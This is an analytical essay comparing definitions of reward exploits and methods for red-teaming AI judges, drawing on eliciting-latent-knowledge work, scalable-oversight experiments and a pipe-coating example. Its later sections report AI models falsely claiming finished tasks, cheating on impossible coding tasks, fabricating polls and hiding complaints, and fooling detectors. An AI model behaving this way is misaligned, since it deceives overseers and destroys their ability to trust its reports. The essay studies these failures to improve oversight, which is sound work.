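Under Christiano and colleagues' success condition, a solution fails if the trained model responds to any question with an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another.

 

The trained model must also run about as fast as the original and do its main task about as well, or developers might not use it. Ignorance does not violate the condition, so a model that calls the coating harmless in version (b) of the coating case still meets it.

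Everything then depends on "know". Christiano and colleagues offer no formal definition, but they list features that together make a strong case that a model knew the better answer. Applied to a model that reports a stolen diamond as safe, they are roughly these:

- The question is plainly about something in the world, here whether the diamond is in the room.
- The two answers are very different, as "yes" and "no" are.
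- The fact has observable effects that people roughly understand. For example, a diamond in the room normally appears on camera.
- The model understands how people use the relevant words, and would answer correctly in cases where people could work out the answer, if its training rewarded this.
- The fact matters to the task on which developers trained the model, so the best output would be different if the fact were different.
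- Some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact, and the model does its task better because of this.
- In this particular case, the same feature makes the model's output fit the real world much better than it would fit a world in which the given answer was true.

The last two distinguish knowledge from coincidental correlation. If most toxic compounds in a model's training data had long names, an internal count of letters would correlate with toxicity, but having that count would not mean the model knew that a compound was toxic.

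The criterion about the training task fits the vault better than the coating. The vault's predictor learned to predict footage, and a theft affects the footage. The coating model learned from reviewers' scores, which are the same for a toxic coating as for a harmless one. Any information the model has about the toxin must therefore have helped with some other task, such as predicting the text of chemistry papers earlier in training. Language models usually have such earlier training, and Christiano and colleagues don't treat the criteria as necessary conditions. Still, a tester applying them would have to consider everything the model learned from, not only the reviewers' scores.

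### Narrow questions

Christiano and colleagues limit the problem to what they call *narrow elicitation*. The reporter has to answer a question only if people already understand it and its answer would be unambiguous to someone who knew what had happened.

The reporter is mainly meant to distinguish the ordinary explanation of why things look fine from the alternatives. A person may look healthy on camera because they are healthy, or because somebody has replaced them with an actor or a moving picture. If they have been replaced, the reporter must not claim that the ordinary explanation is true, but it doesn't have to explain how the replacement works.

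Two of their examples show the limit. Suppose tiny machines in Bob's brain influence his neurons. If Alice asks Bob for a random number and he picks 7, the reporter may attribute this to chance, because people have no better explanation of such choices. If Alice asks for the capital of France and a machine produces the answer "Paris", the reporter may not claim that Bob remembered it from school, because people would normally explain the answer that way and here the explanation is false.

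The other example involves people who believe that bad air, or miasma, causes flu, while the AI system knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the system could reasonably attribute this to miasma, because the pattern people use that word for has a real cause. That explanation would not be reasonable if someone had poisoned the guests. Christiano and colleagues admit that the boundaries are fuzzy, and they would not count a mistake about miasma as a clear failure.

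They think narrow answers may be enough for safety because people can postpone the hard questions. An AI system that keeps people alive, healthy and free to grow wiser can let them decide later what they want, which is the purpose of the chain of successors. Narrow elicitation does not cover subtle manipulation, so their approach also needs the separate averaging method.

### Why the definition is attractive

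This definition doesn't require a judge with more knowledge than the model. An ideal reviewer of the coating may need chemistry that nobody has discovered, but under this definition the relevant chemistry is already in the model, and the reviewers only need access to it. The puzzle about one-way functions also has an answer under this definition, because a producer that sent random bits has the information that it did.

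The third definition also picks out failures that a search can target. Most ways of interfering with a camera produce a black screen or an obviously false picture. Christiano and colleagues point out that replacing people with moving pictures could produce almost any image, and that the image looks normal only if someone worked hard to make it so. A search that reliably finds convincing forgeries must therefore use information about what is really happening and what the camera will show, which is the information the third definition relies on.

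The argument works less well for simple flaws. Suppose an additive makes coatings last longer in laboratory tests but releases a toxin after eight years, and neither the model nor anyone else has any information about the toxin. Reviewers like durable coatings, so selection for high scores might raise the share of proposals with the additive from 1% to 50%. Optimisation has then made toxic coatings fifty times as common. These coatings are reward exploits under the formal definition but ordinary mistakes under the third definition.

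*Towards formalizing universality*, a forum post about when a judge is better informed than a computation, offers a partial remedy. If someone selects among many computations, one of them may trick the judge by luck, so the post proposes requiring the judge to be better informed than the whole process, including the selection. This helps if the selection process has information about the trick. In the additive example, the selection process receives only the reviewers' scores, so the reviewers still can't learn anything from it.

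I think the definition therefore covers only part of what we have called reward exploits, though probably the part that gets worse fastest as models improve. A more capable model has more information that its judges lack, and can use it to find more elaborate ways to get a high score.

### Knowledge without a definition

Since no formal definition of knowledge exists, Christiano and colleagues leave it to human judgement whether a model "really knew". They argue that this does no harm yet, because every method they consider has a counterexample in which the model plainly knows the better answer. In their view, finding a method whose failures are debatable would be real progress.

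That reply is good for their purpose, which is to find flaws in training methods on paper, because the inventor of a counterexample can stipulate what happens inside the model. A red team with a real model and a suspicious output can't do that. It would have to ask the available judges whether the model knew, and they could be wrong about this as well as about the coating.

*Towards formalizing universality* examines several ways of attributing beliefs to a computation. We could ask it questions, if it can answer them. We could treat it as pursuing a goal and infer which beliefs would make its choices sensible, as when a chess program's moves suggest that it values a pawn as much as three extra turns. Or we could look at how its behaviour depends on the facts. If a program outputs 1 for the number 113,327, and would have output 0 had the number been composite, we might conclude that it knows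 the number is prime. A program that outputs 1 for every number gives the same answer without knowing whether the number is prime. But 113,327 could not have been composite, and the post leaves open whether anyone can make such impossible suppositions precise.

Different methods can attribute different beliefs to the same computation. The post accepts all reasonable methods and requires the judge to be better informed than every set of beliefs they produce. A method is unreasonable if it supplies the knowledge that it attributes to the computation. For instance, a sufficiently elaborate code could turn a list of random numbers into a chemistry textbook, but the chemistry would come from the code.

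To compare two sets of beliefs, the post takes the viewpoint of a third party. Let J(X) be the judge's estimate of some quantity X, let Φ be a fact about what the judge and the producer believe, and let E be the third party's own expectation. The judge *dominates* the producer if

E[X | Φ] = E[J(X) | Φ]

for every such quantity and every suitably simple Φ. In other words, the third party trusts the judge's estimate even after learning what the producer believes. Suppose we hear that the reviewers put the chance of a toxin at 1% and that the model's internal state implies 40%. If we would still say 1%, the reviewers may dominate the model. If we would move towards 40%, they don't.

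This is close to the efficient estimate, since in both cases the producer's beliefs should not help anyone correct the judge. But it makes the verdict depend on whose expectation E is. For example, a company's engineers might trust the reviewers while the city's residents trust the model. The post expresses hope for a better definition based on justified belief, but admits, "I have no idea how to define knowledge or justified belief".

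### Concepts that do not match

Even a model that clearly has information may not hold it in a form that answers our question. A program could simulate a room atom by atom, with Alice and Bob inside. Its variables would determine whether Alice is angry, but none of them would stand for anger. To read her mood from these variables, someone would need a rule that connects arrangements of atoms to moods, and it is unclear whether the knowledge of her mood would be in the program or in the rule.

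Christiano and colleagues call this an *ontology mismatch*. They think it is useful to imagine a model that represents atoms where people think of solid objects, but that such a clean difference is unlikely to be the problem in practice. They worry more about messy computations that a person might not recognise as using concepts at all. In the worst case, the model that predicts best has no part that corresponds to "diamond". It is then hard to distinguish a model that expresses its own beliefs in words from one that only predicts what people would say.

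Their main reply is narrow elicitation. If what people ask about affects what they observe, a model that predicts those observations well must somehow track it, whatever form its variables take. This seems right for a theft or a poisoning. The city only needs to know whether people who drink the water will fall ill, not the toxin's name or how it forms. The reply helps less when people have no concept yet of the harm itself, because they would not know what to ask.

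### Worse by what standard

The success condition uses "worse" for answers, where it mostly means less accurate. A design or a piece of advice can be bad even if every statement in it is true. To get from a model's knowledge to the value of its output, we need a rule for valuing outcomes:

E[V(y) | K] = Σ P(s | K) u(y, s), summed over possible states of the world s.

The model's information K supplies the probabilities P, but the function u, which gives the value of output y in state s, has to come from another source. In version (c), even if K includes every relevant fact, it doesn't determine whether approval was a mistake.

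A very capable model might also predict what people would value after reflection, but someone would first have to choose the kind of reflection, which is the same problem as specifying an idealized overseer.

The natural solution is to combine the model's facts with the judge's values. V is then the score the judge would give after hearing a direct translator's answers to every relevant question. This definition is close to Google DeepMind's idea of an overseer who understands all of a system's reasons. It works well when almost any judge would consider the missing fact decisive, as with a toxin in drinking water.

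### The theory in 2025 and 2026

The 2021 report was fairly hopeful. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution is possible, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, has since moved to more mathematical questions about estimating what a network will do.

One of these, the Alignment Research Center's *Research update*, continues the idea of an efficient estimate. It concerns hypothetical algorithms that estimate a mathematical quantity from a set of arguments about it, and tries to formalise a "principle of unpredictable errors", under which such an algorithm should not be able to predict its own errors.

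In 2025, the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* set out a narrower goal. It starts from a plan in which a detector C marks each output of a model M as catastrophic (1) or not (0), and developers train M to make the average of C(M(x)) small, even on inputs x chosen to make it large. The plan could fail because a model smarter than the detector could fool it, or because catastrophes may be too rare to find by trying random inputs. The post mostly sets aside the first problem, which is the one that concerns reward exploits, and works on the second.

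It argues that understanding a network's structure can replace much trial and error. Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Measuring the resulting 10⁻¹⁸ probability of a catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸ random trials, while estimating the probability of each condition separately would take about three million trials in total.

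The post's *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that this kind of reasoning can always do at least as well as sampling. For every type of network, there should be an algorithm that, given a suitable explanation of a particular network's structure, estimates its average output as accurately as random trials would in the same time. The algorithm has to be "mechanistic", which the post does not formally define. Roughly, it may not assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network outputs 1 on all hundred inputs tested, but the explanation gives no reason for this and suggests an average of 0. The algorithm then adds only those hundred cases to its estimate and does not conclude that the average is 1.

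The explanation can be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, because only the algorithm has to process it. Nobody has to translate everything the model has learned into human concepts. But somebody still has to specify which outputs are catastrophic, so the detector's own errors remain.

The mathematical results so far concern simple cases. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports a method that estimates the average output of a wide, randomly initialised network more accurately than sampling does, without running the network. The paper compares this result to part of the base case in a proof by induction, and trained networks are left for future work. An untrained network has learned nothing, so the result does not yet help determine what a model knows.

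The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's personal account, describes the plan for trained networks. Developers would watch the whole training process and add each new fact the model learned to the estimator's explanation. If a model learned that a chemical improves refrigerators and ruins the ozone layer, the estimator would have the same information when it assessed the model's plans. The account calls such an overseer "epistemically competitive" with the model, which is also the aim of informed oversight.

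Watching training matters because the finished model may be unreadable. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no feasible inspection of its code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. If training could hide a fact this way, it would be best to record the fact while the model was learning it. But the researcher concedes that the group does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and using it in an estimate. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), David Matolcsi questioned how anyone would find suitable explanations. In a 2026 comment on it, someone who had returned to the center wrote that its answers had become much clearer and easier to falsify, though not necessarily more comforting.

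The part of the programme closest to the SmartVault is *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which aims to notice when an output looks good for the wrong reasons, for example because someone hacked the cameras. According to the 2026 account, nobody has turned this aim into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and the work is mostly on hold. The account also calls the question of what to align a model *to* the most neglected part of the agenda, so the theory still lacks the function u as well.

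## Cases on which the three definitions disagree

Every reviewer gave all four versions of the pipe coating 9 out of 10. The table shows the verdict on each version under each definition, where "failure" means the city would have done better with the usual product.

| Version | Idealized overseer | Later consequences | What the model knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Toxin that the model's internal state registers | Failure. An overseer who understands the model's reasons learns about the toxin. | Failure, from the eighth year. | Failure, from the day of the proposal. |
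| (b) Toxin that nobody had evidence of | Failure if the overseer's facts include the coating's true chemistry. No failure if they include only the model's reasons. | Failure, from the eighth year. | Ordinary error. The model had no information that the reviewers lacked. |
| (c) Shorter life, fewer dug-up streets | Perhaps no verdict, because well-informed overseers split. | Depends on how much the spared streets are worth. A short horizon favours the coating, because it wears out later. | No verdict. The facts do not settle whether approval was a mistake. |
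| (d) Sound coating, freak flood | No failure, unless the overseer's facts include the flood. | Failure by the actual outcome, no failure by the expected one. | No failure. |

The definitions agree on (a), but applying them would reveal the problem at very different times. A developer who could read the model's internal state would reject the coating before anyone lined a pipe with it, while a city that relied on consequences would discover the problem only after it appeared in the drinking water.

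Most of the table comes from one calculation. Let D be the value of the new coating minus the value of the usual product. With the values used earlier, D is 9 − 8 = 1 if the coating is harmless and 0 − 8 = −8 if it is toxic. The coating is a failure if

E[D | information] < 0,

and the definitions differ in what counts as the information. For the overseer it is whatever facts the idealization supplies, and for the knowledge definition it is the model's own information K. For consequences it is what actually happened. Suppose that in (b) the evidence implied a 1% chance of a toxin. Given K, D then averages 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−8) = 0.91, so the coating looks better than the usual product, but its actual value is −8. In (c) everybody has the same information and people disagree about D itself.

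### A pipe lining that leached

Something close to version (b) happened in Massachusetts. According to *Prenatal exposure to tetrachloroethylene-contaminated drinking water and the risk of congenital anomalies*, a manufacturer introduced a vinyl lining for water pipes in the late 1960s to solve taste and odour problems. Workers painted it on with a solvent, tetrachloroethylene (PCE), and let the pipes dry for 48 hours before shipping them. PCE evaporates easily, so the manufacturer assumed most of it would be gone by the time the pipes were installed. In 1980, when Massachusetts had about 660 miles of the pipe, officials discovered that PCE was leaching into the public water supply.

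The lining fails when judged by its consequences. An overseer who knew only what the manufacturer believed would have approved it, but one who knew the chemistry of the dried lining would not have. The knowledge definition gives a less clear answer than in (b), because the manufacturer knew that the solvent had gone into the lining and presumably could have soaked a dried pipe in water to see what came out.

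A comment by leogao on *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (johnswentworth, 2022) distinguishes harm that an AI system intends, harm that it foresees as a side effect but doesn't care about, and harm that it doesn't foresee. Unforeseen harm ranges from negligence, where the system could have worked out the consequences, to harm that it could not have prevented however hard it tried. Version (b) belongs at the unavoidable end, and the Massachusetts lining seems closer to negligence.

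### Whether the model has to know

Under the knowledge definition, (a) is an exploit and (b) is not, although the residents drink the same water in both cases. The best reason to separate them is that they need different remedies. If the model had the information, its developers can try to extract it or stop rewarding the model for concealing it. If the model lacked the information, questioning it is pointless and somebody has to test the coating. Shah and colleagues separate misalignment from mistakes on similar grounds. They also expect severe harm to be much less likely from AI mistakes than from misalignment or deliberate misuse, because ordinary safety engineering has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely rare.

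The worst cases may also require a system to know what people would notice. In the comments on johnswentworth's post, Buck argues that people will be watching for AI systems that try to gain power, so a system that succeeds unnoticed has probably thought about what they would notice. Buck accepts that a powerful enough system might not need to consider this, just as people can build a house on an ant colony without considering how the ants will resist, but thinks this less likely. johnswentworth expects the difference in ability to be about as large as that between people and ants. On that view, a system could do great harm that its overseers never ask about, without having any reason to deceive them.

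The argument against requiring a model to know about its exploit starts from the formal definition, which has no such condition. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* gives the example of a reward model that reinforces a word such as "genuinely" more than its developers intended. The language model can overuse the word without knowing it. That exploit is trivial, but selection could make a toxic additive more common in the same way.

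A definition that requires knowledge could favor ignorant systems. Shah and colleagues imagine a trading system that is rewarded for making money and penalized when caught insider trading. Training might select a system that "honestly believes" its trades are legitimate, perhaps because it forgets the fraud. They still count this as misalignment, because their notion of knowledge covers the training process as well as the finished system. A definition that considered only the finished system's knowledge would not. leogao points out that a system that expects people to read its predictions and shut it down may similarly look for plans whose harm it cannot foresee.

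It is also often unclear what a model knew. In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt reports that models which had claimed to finish a task typically admitted, as soon as they were asked directly, that they hadn't. This suggests that they had the information "at some level", but Greenblatt is unsure whether it was readily available to them when they wrote their reports. Other models got key facts wrong, apparently because another AI's write-up had misled them. If one agent cheats and a second sincerely reports its success, the second doesn't know that its report is false, though the system as a whole contains the information.

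One reply to Greenblatt's post is that innocent mistakes may be the more dangerous kind. Overselling shows up even on fairly easy tasks, where people notice it and complain. If developers fix it so that models seem to be trying their best, the models might still be unable to solve the hardest safety problems reliably. They might produce wrong solutions that look right both to people and to the models. Asking such a model whether it had cut corners would not reveal the mistakes, because it would truthfully answer no.

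Bowkis and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about automated safety research. They focus on research that passes extensive human checks and strongly indicates that the next system is safe, but is wrong. They set aside sabotage by the AI agents and cases in which researchers know they have failed to find a solution. For comparison, they cite failures that developers could measure in tests. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples.

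This shows only that the usual ways of catching dishonesty miss innocent mistakes, not that such mistakes will do more harm overall. The harm they do depends mainly on whether people can find them before the stakes are high. The water company could line one street and wait ten years, which is the sort of precaution Shah and colleagues rely on. Bowkis and colleagues worry about a decision to deploy a very powerful system, where a small trial may not reveal the danger. The two groups disagree less than they seem to, because Shah and colleagues name new technologies with unforeseen dangers as one of two settings where a mistake could most plausibly cause severe harm. Their example is "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules. If scientists had not already warned about it, an AI system might have developed it without understanding the risk.

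It is better to define an exploit without reference to what the model knew. A coating that wins approval because selection favoured a flaw that reviewers miss is an exploit whether or not the model knew of the flaw. It is still worth recording separately whether the model knew, because that determines what the developers should do next.

### The evidence or the result

Versions (b) and (d) are hard to distinguish using a single case. Suppose the flood in (d) also had a 1% chance and would also cost the city 8 points. In both versions, D then has an expected value of 0.91 given the evidence, but its actual value is −8. A rule based on the evidence therefore passes both versions, while a rule based on the actual result fails both.

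The two cases give different results if a hundred cities use each coating. In (b), all hundred end up with toxic water and the average of D is −8. In (d), about one city has the flood and ninety-nine do not, so the average is about (99 − 8)/100 = 0.91. Repeated use averages out the luck of the flood but does not reduce the average harm from the toxin. This supports the compromise of holding the facts about the output fixed while averaging over outside events, because the average result approaches that value when many cities use the same product.

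Judging a decision by the available evidence is fairer to whoever made it. Nobody would call the engineers in (d) incompetent, and a model that lost reward for every unlucky result would receive a noisier training signal without learning anything about coatings. But "the evidence available" is a bad standard for a producer who can decide how much evidence to collect. The manufacturer of the Massachusetts lining had no evidence against it, apparently in part because nobody had checked the dried pipes. An AI system trained on this standard could do well by skipping a test that might count against its proposal. The standard should at least include evidence that the producer could have obtained with reasonable effort, which is how leogao's category of negligence differs from an unavoidable accident.

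The dispute is also mainly about first uses. Once one city in (b) reports a toxin, the next city's evidence includes that result, so both rules reject the coating.

An exploit is an output whose score exceeds its worth, so the result with luck averaged out is a better standard for identifying one than the evidence, which is better suited to deciding whether the model reasoned badly.

### When ideal judges split

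In (c), some admissible idealizations of the reviewers would approve the coating and others would reject it. A developer who trains on their verdicts has to score such cases somehow.

The strictest rule counts a split as a failure, so an output passes only if every ideal judge approves. If there are 50 admissible ideal judges, and each has an independent 5% chance of rejecting a good proposal, the proposal passes with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Training would reward whatever nobody objects to, and the water company would mostly get the usual product. With real reviewers, training would also reward obscuring the trade-off, since people who don't notice it won't disagree about it.

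Under the most lenient rule, an output fails only if every ideal judge rejects it. By the same arithmetic, if each idealization has a 5% chance of approving a bad proposal, the chance that at least one does is about 92%. Idealizations of the same reviewers would not be independent, so both figures are exaggerated, but the chance still rises with the number of idealizations. Training would reward a search for any one idealization that approves the output. Shah and colleagues describe a city-planning system that fabricates polls and hides complaints because it believes that residents would agree with its plan "if they knew better". Under the lenient rule, that system's output would pass if just one admissible idealization of the residents agreed with the plan.

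A third rule treats a split as undecided. Christiano and colleagues' rule for training a reporter, which penalises an answer only if another is clearly better, is a version of this. Their rule penalises neither the new coating in (c) nor the usual product when the two are compared. They accept that people will often make no judgement, provided that those people are confident in a reasonable number of cases. They also note that the rule can't separate good forecasts from bad ones without more samples, because if the diamond does stay in the room, a reporter that gave this a 10% chance is not unambiguously worse than one that gave it 90%.

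The rule has another weakness when developers apply it to designs. An undecided output gets no penalty, just like an excellent one, so a system that cannot reliably produce excellent proposals could avoid the penalty by making disputable ones. Leaving undecided comparisons out of the training data is safer, but the model's behaviour on them will then depend on what it learned elsewhere.

Undecided is still the most accurate label for (c), but developers can often make such cases decidable by changing what the model delivers. Ideal judges disagree about whether the city should use the coating. They would probably all approve of a proposal that states the shorter life and the spared streets and asks the city to choose, and all reject one that hides the shorter life. Shah and colleagues' safer design patterns include a similar approach, in which the system tells users about its actions and checks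 with them before any important, irreversible step.

A red team can report the undecided outputs separately. If every admissible judge rejects 40 of 1,000 outputs and the judges split on another 160, the failure rate is between 4% and 20%. A single figure would not show whether the team had applied the strict or the lenient rule.

### What each definition takes from the others

The overseer in (a) rejects the coating only because the model's internal state contains information about the toxin and somebody has told the overseer. That is why Shah and colleagues want their overseer to understand everything behind the system's output. An overseer who has to ask for this information also needs to know what to ask. johnswentworth doubts that people can find the right questions for a system much more capable than they are. They could ask the system which questions matter, but they would have to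 judge that answer too.

Someone has to value the consequences, and in Liang and colleagues' formula that is the person who took the advice. They also tried a version of their training, "oracle hindsight", in which the evaluator sees all the information about the outcome, not just whether the purchase met the requirement. This evaluator is close to an idealized overseer who judges the advice after the sale.

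The Massachusetts water shows that the valuation can matter a lot even when anyone can measure the pollutant. *Occurrence of mental illness following prenatal and early childhood exposure to tetrachloroethylene* reports PCE levels on Cape Cod between 1.5 and 7,750 micrograms per litre. Replacing the pipes would have been too expensive, so the water companies flushed them to bring the levels below 40, the suggested guide at the time. The limit is now 5, so water with 20 micrograms per litre, which counted as a success after the flushing, would count as a failure today.

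The knowledge definition needs a standard of "worse", because information about a coating does not determine which coating is better. Shah and colleagues define misaligned behaviour as harm that occurs for reasons the system's designers would not endorse, so their definition already depends on an overseer's verdict. Christiano and colleagues also rely on people's averaged verdicts to deal with subtle manipulation.

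These dependencies aren't circular, because the definitions don't all take the same thing from one another. Facts about the coating can come from the model or from later results, but values have to come from people. Whose values to use and how to get the facts in time remain open questions.

### When all three would agree

The definitions give the same verdict if four conditions hold:

1. The model's information is good enough to show which option is really better.
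2. The overseer receives that information.
3. Every admissible overseer, and whoever values the consequences, ranks the options the same way.
4. Luck does not reverse the result, and observers wait long enough to see it.

When the first three conditions hold, the overseer and the model's information favour the same option, and when the fourth also holds, so does the result. Version (a) meets all four conditions for an idealized overseer, although the real reviewers never got the information. Version (b) fails the first condition, (c) the third and (d) the fourth.

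In current practice, the second condition probably fails first. The models Greenblatt describes often left users with the wrong impression of whether a task was finished, even though this is a very simple question. The model usually has the information, everyone agrees that finished work is better, and luck hardly matters. Asking the model directly was often enough to correct the impression, so part of the problem is that users don't ask.

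Friedl and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved that no training strategy that uses only feedback on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback in training is perfect. The theorem does not show how often such training fails, and it does not rule out methods that look inside the model.

For work at the limits of current knowledge, the first condition may fail before the second becomes relevant. A model that proposes a new material might tell a perfectly attentive overseer everything it knows and still be mistaken, like the Massachusetts manufacturer, who thought that two days of drying would be enough.

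## Red-teaming against an answer hidden from the judge

A red team has to decide, within its time and budget, whether each output it finds is a failure. It can't apply the first two definitions directly, because nobody can consult an idealized overseer or wait eight years for each result. The third definition depends on what the model knows, which requires a different kind of test.

The team therefore replaces V with a stand-in, S, which is a verdict that some finite procedure delivers and that the judge under test can't see. Let t be the lowest score that counts as approval. An output y is then a failure of the judge if

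R(y) ≥ t and S(y) = bad.

This definition is operational because anyone can settle every case by following the procedure. The hidden tests that Gabor and colleagues used for code are one example. In 2023, Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research proposed that developers measure a judge's reliability with *proxy failures*, bad outputs that the testers can recognise by some other means.

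Suppose the water company has 100 old coating proposals and laboratory results that its reviewers have never seen. According to the results, 40 of the coatings were harmful and 60 were safe. The reviewers approve 10 of the harmful ones and reject 6 of the safe ones, so their miss rate is 25% and their false-alarm rate is 10%. The team needs both rates because a reviewer who rejects everything never misses a harmful coating.

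The miss rate on ordinary proposals doesn't predict exploits well, because exploits come from selecting high-scoring outputs. If reviewers missed each harmful proposal independently with a probability of 25%, a system that could choose the highest-scoring of 20 would have a 99.7% chance (1 − 0.75²⁰) of having at least one that passes. So the team has to search for outputs with a high R as well as take a sample.

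### Experts who know more than the judge

The closest available substitute for an idealized overseer is someone who knows more than the judge. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed an experimental design called *sandwiching*, in which a model is more capable at a task than a group of non-experts but less capable than a group of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts or anything the experts have written. When the non-experts are satisfied, the experts grade the result. The researchers then repeat the process with another method of oversight, hoping to find one that works the first time, without experts to correct it.

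Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran a first, simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). They replaced the experts with answer keys and let participants use the model only through conversation. One task used exam questions from many specialist subjects. The other used questions about a story of about 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that was too short for reading the story. Participants with access to the model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did without it.

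The experiment was small, with 100 questions and five participants per task. Bowman and colleagues also excluded one participant from each group because these two had beaten the model unaided, with scores of 84% and 89%. The exclusions fit the design, since someone who outperforms the model doesn't count as a non-expert, but they leave only four people per task.

It is also unclear how much the participants were overseeing the model. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found that participants were less likely to answer the exam questions correctly if they had exchanged more than one message with the model. The researchers suggest that part of the gain came from a simple strategy of answering the questions you know and copying the model on the rest.

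Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options. She scores 55% alone. The model is right on 70% of all questions, including 70% of those she doesn't know. If she answers the questions she knows and accepts the model's answers on the rest, she scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 82%. This is higher than either of them scores alone, even though she hasn't examined any of the model's arguments. Her advantage over the model disappears once it knows everything she knows.

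Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 192 participants, using questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. Participants were unlikely to know the answers. Each participant answered four two-option questions, and the model's initial answer was right on exactly three of them. After talking to the model, participants were right 71% of the time, less than the 75% they would have scored by copying its initial answers.

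For a red team, the more useful figure is how often participants failed to correct the model when its initial answer was wrong. They failed in 62.5% of these 192 cases and reached the right answer in the other 72. In 20 of the 72 successes, the participants contributed little because the model supported the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, they got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from its replies.

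Larger and more recent experiments have found the same weakness. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items with reference answers. The tasks included spotting deception, checking facts and deciding whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous. Unaided committees of three people were right on 62.5% of the items, and the main comparison model on 65.3%.

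Shi and colleagues tried two kinds of help. In one, a model offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, a model split the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people became much worse at correcting the model that had helped them:

| Type of help | Overall accuracy, before and after | Accuracy where the model was wrong, before and after | Change where the model was right |
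|---|---|---|---|
| Several candidate answers | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Task split into smaller questions | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | +11.5 points |

On detailed plans that were unsafe, the committees' accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with the first kind of help and to 84.9% with the second. The comparison was not randomised, so the help may not account for the whole drop. But without the reference answers, nobody could have picked out the items the model got wrong, and they would have seen little change in the overall figures.

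Experts are a weaker stand-in when they disagree or make mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of deciding how relevant an experiment on one model is to whether a later model is scheming. They expect experts to keep disagreeing about some such questions even after splitting a large assessment into smaller parts. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI assessments of teaching videos, experts caught 44% of the errors the researchers had planted and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. If those experts had supplied S, more than half the planted errors would have counted as good work.

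### Flaws that the testers already know

Preparing the flaws in advance is one way to avoid depending on an expert's opinion during the test. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets of long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other subjects. Experts checked which solutions were correct and marked or described the errors in most of the flawed ones. A judge must decide whether a solution is flawed and, if so, identify the error.

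The second task matters because a judge can reject a bad solution for a bad reason. On the medical questions, the best model identified the marked error in 80% of the flawed solutions, compared with 34% for a single clinician. In the hardest test, the arguments about computer programs had correct conclusions but faulty reasoning. The best model found the fault in 40% of these arguments, and the human experts found it in 26%. A red team that checked only whether the judge had accepted a true conclusion would not notice when the judge missed the fault.

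These datasets have two weaknesses as stand-ins. A person or a model wrote many of the flaws on purpose, and a system trained on a judge's scores might produce quite different ones. The best models also match or outperform the experts on most of the datasets. The medical annotations combined several clinicians' views, so they can be better than any one clinician's. But if a model finds a real error that none of the clinicians marked, its answer is graded as wrong, as happened with the faulty answer keys in physics.

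Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, plant flaws instead of looking for them. They take a description of an experiment from a published machine learning paper and use a language model to make one small change that undermines it. A typical change affects about 2% of a 1,050-word description. The judge sees both versions and has to pick the sounder one. The original can have flaws of its own, since the answer only requires the altered version to be worse.

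Ebadian and colleagues show models each of the 1,858 pairs twice, once in each order. The best models chose the original both times for 78% to 79% of the pairs. Human reviewers checked a sample and estimated that 86% of the pairs were valid, meaning that the change had made the experiment worse.

The invalid pairs make the failure rate on valid pairs uncertain. If a judge fails on 22% of all pairs and 14% of the pairs are invalid, its failure rate on valid pairs could be anywhere from 9% to 26%. It is 9% (8/86) if the judge failed on every invalid pair, and 26% (22/86) if it failed on none of them. The researchers had also removed pairs that were easy for some models, so neither rate applies to flawed experiments in general.

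### Past decisions whose outcomes are known

A red team can test a judge against delayed consequences without waiting for them by using decisions whose consequences have already happened. It gives the judge only the evidence available at the time and keeps the outcome hidden. For example, it could ask reviewers to assess the vinyl pipe lining of the late 1960s from the manufacturer's own information, then score their verdicts against what Massachusetts officials discovered some twelve years later, in 1980. Simulated outcomes, like those in Liang and colleagues' training method, can't stand in for delayed consequences, because a simulator is another judge available now.

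The main risk is that the judge already knows the outcome. A language model's training data may include what happened to the Massachusetts pipes, which could lead it to reject the lining without noticing anything wrong with the evidence. Suppose a judge can spot 40% of bad decisions by reasoning, but was trained on the outcomes of half the decisions in the test. It then catches 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 70% of the bad ones. The red team reports a miss rate of 30%, when the rate on new decisions would be 60%. Such leaks always make the judge look better than it is. They can also occur with human experts, since an engineer who trained after 1980 may have learned to distrust solvents in pipe linings.

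Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr ran into this problem in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), when they tested forecasts by two OpenAI models. For one test they took 175 pairs of questions from an existing collection, excluding questions that would be settled before 2025 because the models might have seen the answers. In 2023 that left only questions nobody could answer yet. Their method didn't need the answers, but a test on past decisions does.

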